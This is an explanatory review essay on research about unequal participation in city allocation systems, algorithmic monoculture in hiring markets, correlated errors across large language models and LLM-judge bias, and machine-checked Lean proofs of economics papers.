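Garg drew a general argument from these projects in *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews*, a solo paper published in *SIGecom Exchanges* in 2025. He starts with a belief central to his field, that people know things a government doesn't and that a well-designed system can bring this knowledge out. But taking part requires time and know-how even when it is free, and people who are better off usually have more of both. When repairs or school places are scarce, a system that responds to participants will favour them over everyone else. Asking people therefore brings in information but also skews the allocation. Garg concludes that a city should ask only if participation is roughly equal or the system can work well despite the differences.

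The evidence that advantaged people participate more is strong for 311 reports and school applications, but less consistent for participatory budgeting. Fewer than 100,000 people vote in New York's participatory budgeting, which Garg estimates is under 2% of the city's residents aged over ten. Some researchers have found unequal turnout by race, education and home ownership, while others report that the process draws disadvantaged groups into civic life. Studies of where the money goes are also mixed. Low turnout may also do less harm here, because people who don't vote still benefit if they agree with those who do.

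Garg's clearest example is tree planting in New York, where residents could once ask the city to plant a tree at a particular spot. He compared requests from 2015 to 2024 across the city's postal areas, accounting for population. Residents of richer areas made more requests. Each additional point on an index of vulnerability to heat was associated with about 149 fewer requests, so people in the areas that most needed shade tended to ask for it least. The city has since stopped taking requests and now plants in cycles, starting with the neighbourhoods most vulnerable to heat.

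The comparison can't show whether people in hotter areas wanted fewer trees or were less likely to ask. Repeat reports wouldn't settle this, since two people rarely request the same new tree. This may not matter much for Garg's argument, because a city that followed the requests would have planted too few trees where heat is most dangerous.

Even so, he regards the end of requests as a warning that agencies may stop asking people at all if designers don't correct the skew. He would prefer the agency to decide how many trees each neighbourhood gets and let residents' requests help determine the exact spots. This would prevent a neighbourhood that makes many requests from taking trees from one that makes few. It works less well where a single district includes both rich and poor areas, since the richer residents could still dominate the requests within it.

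The planting proposal is an example of what the essay calls "best of both worlds", meaning that a system should use participants' preferences and still provide a good enough service to everyone else. Feeding America, a network that distributes donated food, already does something similar. Its food banks bid for deliveries, and small ones without staff to spare can describe their needs to an employee who bids for them. Garg acknowledges that a better default for some people may leave less for those who make the effort to participate. He wants policymakers and the public to make that trade-off openly.

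He also suggests, though he has not yet proved it in a model, that asking people what they want may be worthwhile only when their preferences differ more than their ability to participate does. By that standard, asking makes more sense for high schools, where families want very different things, than for deciding which neighbourhoods need shade.

In this argument, participation matters mainly as a source of information. People may also value a say in decisions that affect them, even if it doesn't improve the resulting allocation. If so, a city that replaces requests with an expert schedule deprives residents of that say, even if it places the trees well. The city also loses a way to learn when its experts have misunderstood what people need.

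In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) show that a narrow form of participation can miss what people want. They studied San Francisco's school assignment system, which the district voted in 2018 to redesign. Families could rank any of 72 elementary schools, but an advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, so that their children wouldn't have to go elsewhere for one. Families couldn't express that by ranking existing schools. Robertson and Salehi want families to be able to debate the system's goals and help set its rules, as well as choose among its options.

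Garg answers this only indirectly in his essay. His preferred reforms keep a role for residents, and he accepts that giving some people's votes extra weight may conflict with the principle of one person, one vote. He also argues that people won't regard a process as legitimate if mainly advantaged people take part, which is also a problem for participation as a form of voice. But he doesn't say how much allocative efficiency a city should give up to give people a say.

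Deliberation would make unequal participation harder to address, because attending meetings takes more time than filling in a form. Robertson and Salehi recognise this and call for help with transport and childcare. Citizens' assemblies, which Garg discusses as a possible model, go further by selecting a balanced panel from those who volunteer. This gives underrepresented groups more say in the discussion, but most residents still have no direct part in it.

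## Algorithmic monoculture in hiring and in language models

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms whose outputs agree more than independent ones would. The term comes from agriculture, where a single crop planted everywhere can fail all at once. If most employers in an industry screened applicants with one program, all of them could reject an applicant because the program made the same error each time. Researchers use the term "polyculture" for the opposite case, in which each decision-maker evaluates people independently.

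Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published the first formal model of the subject in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In the model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, from the same pool. Each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a shared ranking that is more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that both firms may rationally choose the shared ranking but hire worse candidates, on average, than if both had used their own.

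This happens because the firm that hires second from a shared ranking always gets that ranking's second choice. With its own ranking, it gets its first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. Earlier warnings about monoculture concerned sudden shared failures and harm to particular people, but here the average hire gets worse even if nothing goes wrong. But the loss in the two-firm model is modest and occurs only under certain conditions.

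### Matching markets with many firms

Hiring and college admissions are matching markets, in which both sides have preferences and places are limited. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) modelled such a market with many firms and applicants. Every applicant has a true value, *v*, and all firms want the applicants with the highest values, but they see only scores, each equal to *v* plus a random error, *X*. Under monoculture, all firms see the same score for an applicant, while under polyculture each firm's score has an independent error.

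Applicants rank the firms at random, and there are fewer jobs than applicants. The outcome is a stable matching, which means that no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to the matches they have. Deferred acceptance, the procedure New York uses for its high schools, produces matchings of this kind. In Peng and Garg's model, all firms end up with the same cutoff score, *P*. Applicants receive an offer from every firm where they score above the cutoff, and accept the one they like best. With *m* firms, an applicant therefore gets a job if

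monoculture: v + X > P_mono

polyculture: v + max(X₁, …, X_m) > P_poly

The cutoff is higher under polyculture, because applicants have several chances to clear it and the number of jobs is the same.

Suppose that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and 25 firms have jobs for half the applicants. The cutoff is then 0.5 under monoculture and about 0.96 under polyculture. For one applicant just above the middle and another just below it, the chances are:

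| True value | Outcome | Monoculture | Polyculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Gets a job | 60% | 98% |
| 0.6 | Gets first choice | 60% | 14% |
| 0.4 | Gets a job | 40% | 0% |
| 0.4 | Gets first choice | 40% | 0% |

Polyculture is much better at selecting the strongest applicants. With 25 independent scores, almost everyone gets at least one that is far too generous. Since everyone's best score is too high by a similar amount, the people with the highest best scores are nearly always those with the highest true values. As the number of firms grows, the market gets closer to hiring only the most valuable applicants, even though firms share no information. Under monoculture, each applicant gets only one score, so luck matters just as much with 1,000 firms as with two. With enough firms, polyculture selects better people even if the shared algorithm is much more accurate than any one firm's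 judgement.

In a 2024 paper, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg showed that this depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how often extreme errors occur. If extreme errors are rare enough, as with the bell curve, independent errors effectively cancel out. If the tail is long, the highest scores reflect the largest errors, and in the limit every applicant has the same chance of a job.

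Monoculture has one advantage for applicants. Everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, because anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them. Under polyculture, the same number of people get jobs, but often at firms they like less. The applicant with a true value of 0.6 has a 60% chance of getting their first choice under monoculture and a 40% chance of getting no job. Under polyculture, that applicant is almost certain to get a job, but probably not at their first choice.

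Peng and Garg also studied what happens when some people apply to more firms than others. Extra applications don't help under monoculture, because every firm gives an applicant the same score, but under polyculture each one is another chance at a lucky score, which favours people who can afford to apply widely. American college applications can cost up to $100 each, and students who submitted 15 or more through the Common App in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Unequal applications also make polyculture less accurate, since a weaker applicant who applies everywhere may beat a stronger one who applies once.

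The proofs assume that applicants' preferences over firms are unrelated. In simulations with 1,000 applicants and ten firms, Peng and Garg let applicants favour the same firms, or firms near them, and all three effects kept the same direction. Other assumptions matter more. If firms wanted different qualities in employees, a shared score would give too little weight to an applicant's fit with a particular firm. The model also does not cover algorithms that are biased against a racial or social group, and monoculture could spread that bias through a whole industry.

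### Shared mistakes in language models

Polyculture's advantage depends on independent errors. Employers might hope to get these by buying LLMs from different companies, but until recently there was little large-scale evidence on whether different models make different mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Peng and Nikhil Garg studied this question in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which they presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Stanford's HELM and 349 on Hugging Face's. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

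Two good models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. HELM's questions have three wrong answers each, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. The models' errors on the résumés, measured against the researchers' own ratings, were also strongly correlated.

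Models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards. On Hugging Face, models with the same base architecture or a similar size did too. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links them.

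These results affect the common practice of using one LLM to grade another. When Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, because the judge marked shared mistakes as correct. More accurate models scored too low, since they got no credit for right answers to questions the judge got wrong. Some judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own company. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against known answers for each model it grades.

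They then simulated hiring with the résumé ratings. In one simulation, every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, fewer than 1% would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used a mix of LLMs, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, 75% would get none. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject.

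The team also simulated a full matching market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one job. As Peng and Garg's theory predicts, a single shared LLM gave hired applicants the firms they liked best, but was the worst of the LLM arrangements at selecting people the researchers had rated highly. Applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job under a shared LLM, and increased it sevenfold when firms ranked people at random. The theory predicts no increase under monoculture, but it describes a very large market. In this small one, someone who applies to a single firm can easily lose its only job to a higher-ranked applicant.

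Firms did best when they all drew on a set of five recent models, one from each of five companies, even though those models shared more errors than a random mix did. Their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of independence, which complicates the case for diversity. The set included GPT-4o mini and an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet, which are now old. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so today's models may share even more of their remaining errors, but the study can't confirm this.

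### How much agreement is too much?

The chance figure for HELM assumes that all three wrong answers are equally plausible. Some are surely more plausible than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure ignores this. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) showed how much such assumptions matter. Any claim that models agree too much relies on a null model, an assumption about how often independent models would agree.

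For example, suppose two independent models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If all questions are equally hard, both models are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they should agree on whether they succeed or fail 68% of the time. Now suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model has a 60% chance on each of the rest. Each model's overall accuracy is still 80%. The models always agree on the easy half and agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time on the hard half, so they agree 76% of the time overall. A researcher who ignored difficulty would see eight percentage points of excess agreement, even though the models are independent.

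Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance that model *j* gets item *i* right is

Pr(correct) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

Here θ is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, and *a* is how strongly success on it depends on ability. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. In the main analysis, each item is one answer option, and a model is right if it chooses a correct option or avoids a wrong one. The method can therefore account for wrong answers that models are especially likely to choose.

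The researchers subtracted these predicted probabilities from the actual results (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and measured how strongly the differences were correlated between models. If two models both fail an item that each had a 90% chance of getting right, both differences are −0.9, which is strong evidence of a shared quirk. If each had only a 10% chance, both differences are −0.1, and the joint failure is only weak evidence of one.

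Their first experiment used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, with 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. When the analysis ignored item difficulty, the models' errors looked strongly correlated. Accounting for difficulty removed most of the correlation, and for some pairs the correlation changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That doesn't prove the models are independent, because a flexible enough null model can account for any agreement. At the extreme, it could include a separate list for every question of which models will get it right. Jo and colleagues proved this in general and showed it with data. As they added more kinds of ability to the null model, up to 64, the unexplained correlation shrank towards zero.

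In their second experiment, the researchers kept the null model fixed and changed which models they analysed. OpenAI's models on HELM showed almost no excess correlation when studied alone, but it appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, all one type of model, that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. If every model in a study fails on the same question, researchers using this method will attribute the failures to the question's difficulty. They can detect the shared weakness only if they include a different kind of model that gets the question right, so monoculture becomes harder to detect as more of the models share the same weaknesses.

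The two leaderboards led to different conclusions. On HELM, the models differed mainly in overall ability. They may be independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be too alike for the method to detect what they share, and Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't tell which from the data. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families, but not their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects, so the researchers conclude that some monoculture exists there. This conclusion depends on a judgement that common origins are part of monoculture, and that a null model shouldn't account for them.

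Jo and colleagues recommend choosing null models on theoretical grounds, justifying the choice of models and questions, and reporting whether the conclusions change under other reasonable choices. Their criticism applies to the claim that agreement is excessive but doesn't change the 60% figure, and the hiring simulations don't use a null model. An applicant whose résumé every LLM misreads will be rejected for every job, whether the cause is an unusual résumé or similar training. The cause matters more for the remedy, since buying from a different company won't help if the résumé is hard for every available model to assess.

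Mila Gorecki and Moritz Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity: Which Is It?* (2025) addresses the related tension between monoculture and multiplicity. Under multiplicity, many models fit the same data about equally well, so a person's outcome may depend on an arbitrary choice between them. Gorecki and Hardt, like Kim and colleagues, measured agreement against a null model. Jo and colleagues add that multiplicity, which researchers usually treat as a property of a type of model, also depends on which models a study includes.

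### Is monoculture harmful?

Even where monoculture exists, it may do less harm than its critics fear. Kathleen Creel and several co-authors have argued that it threatens to shut some people out of every opportunity. She particularly objects to automated screening that denies the same people human consideration at every firm, and proposes that firms add some randomness. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that human consideration is of little use to someone who still doesn't get the job. Citing Peng and Garg, they point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed with or without monoculture.

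This reply works well for hiring and college places, but less well when the number of people who can be accepted isn't fixed, for instance if every lender approves anyone above a set credit score. Under polyculture, someone underrated by one algorithm could then get a loan elsewhere without taking it from another borrower.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of accuracy more seriously, but they argue that polyculture isn't the only solution. A single algorithm could average the scores that separate firms would have produced. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm selected the best people, polyculture did nearly as well, and ordinary monoculture did worse. They concede that collecting the information and building the separate algorithms may cost too much. They also doubt that errors under polyculture would be independent, and correlated errors would reduce its advantage.

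The objection they find perhaps most compelling is that if every firm learns from the same records, a good type of candidate that has a few unlucky results early on may never get another chance. Firms with separate records are less likely to all give up on the same people. In simulations of repeated choices between two options, dividing the decision-makers into more independent groups made their combined experience more likely to identify the better option.

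In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extended the 2021 model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that when firms choose their own sources, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable. The argument compares the firms' actual hires with those under the best arrangement. If at least half the value of the best hires comes from people whom other firms had already taken, the actual hires include those people and are worth at least half as much as the best hires. Otherwise, more than half the value was still available, and firms could have gained it by switching to the advice they would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, their actual hires are worth at least as much as they would have gained.

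The proof requires every source to be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without that condition, the loss has no limit. A guarantee of one half also allows a large loss, although Hedden and Raghavan say the actual loss can be much smaller outside unusual cases. The bound concerns the value of the people hired, not which applicants lose out.

### Machine-checked proofs

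For *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo and colleagues provided versions of their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics, and cited Garg's library of such proofs. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, describes a system in which an LLM translates a paper into Lean and Lean checks every step. By July 2026, the library fully covered 20 papers, including 14 of his own and Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 paper. It contained almost a million lines of code, and Garg says he wrote none of them himself. The work revealed unstated assumptions and some faulty proofs of true theorems, but no fatal mistakes. Lean can't check whether the LLM translated a theorem faithfully. The AI system that writes the translations also checks them, so it may miss its own mistakes, and people have so far checked only a few of the translations. Garg has since renamed the library AppliedModelingLib;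 a separate project is also called EconCSLib.
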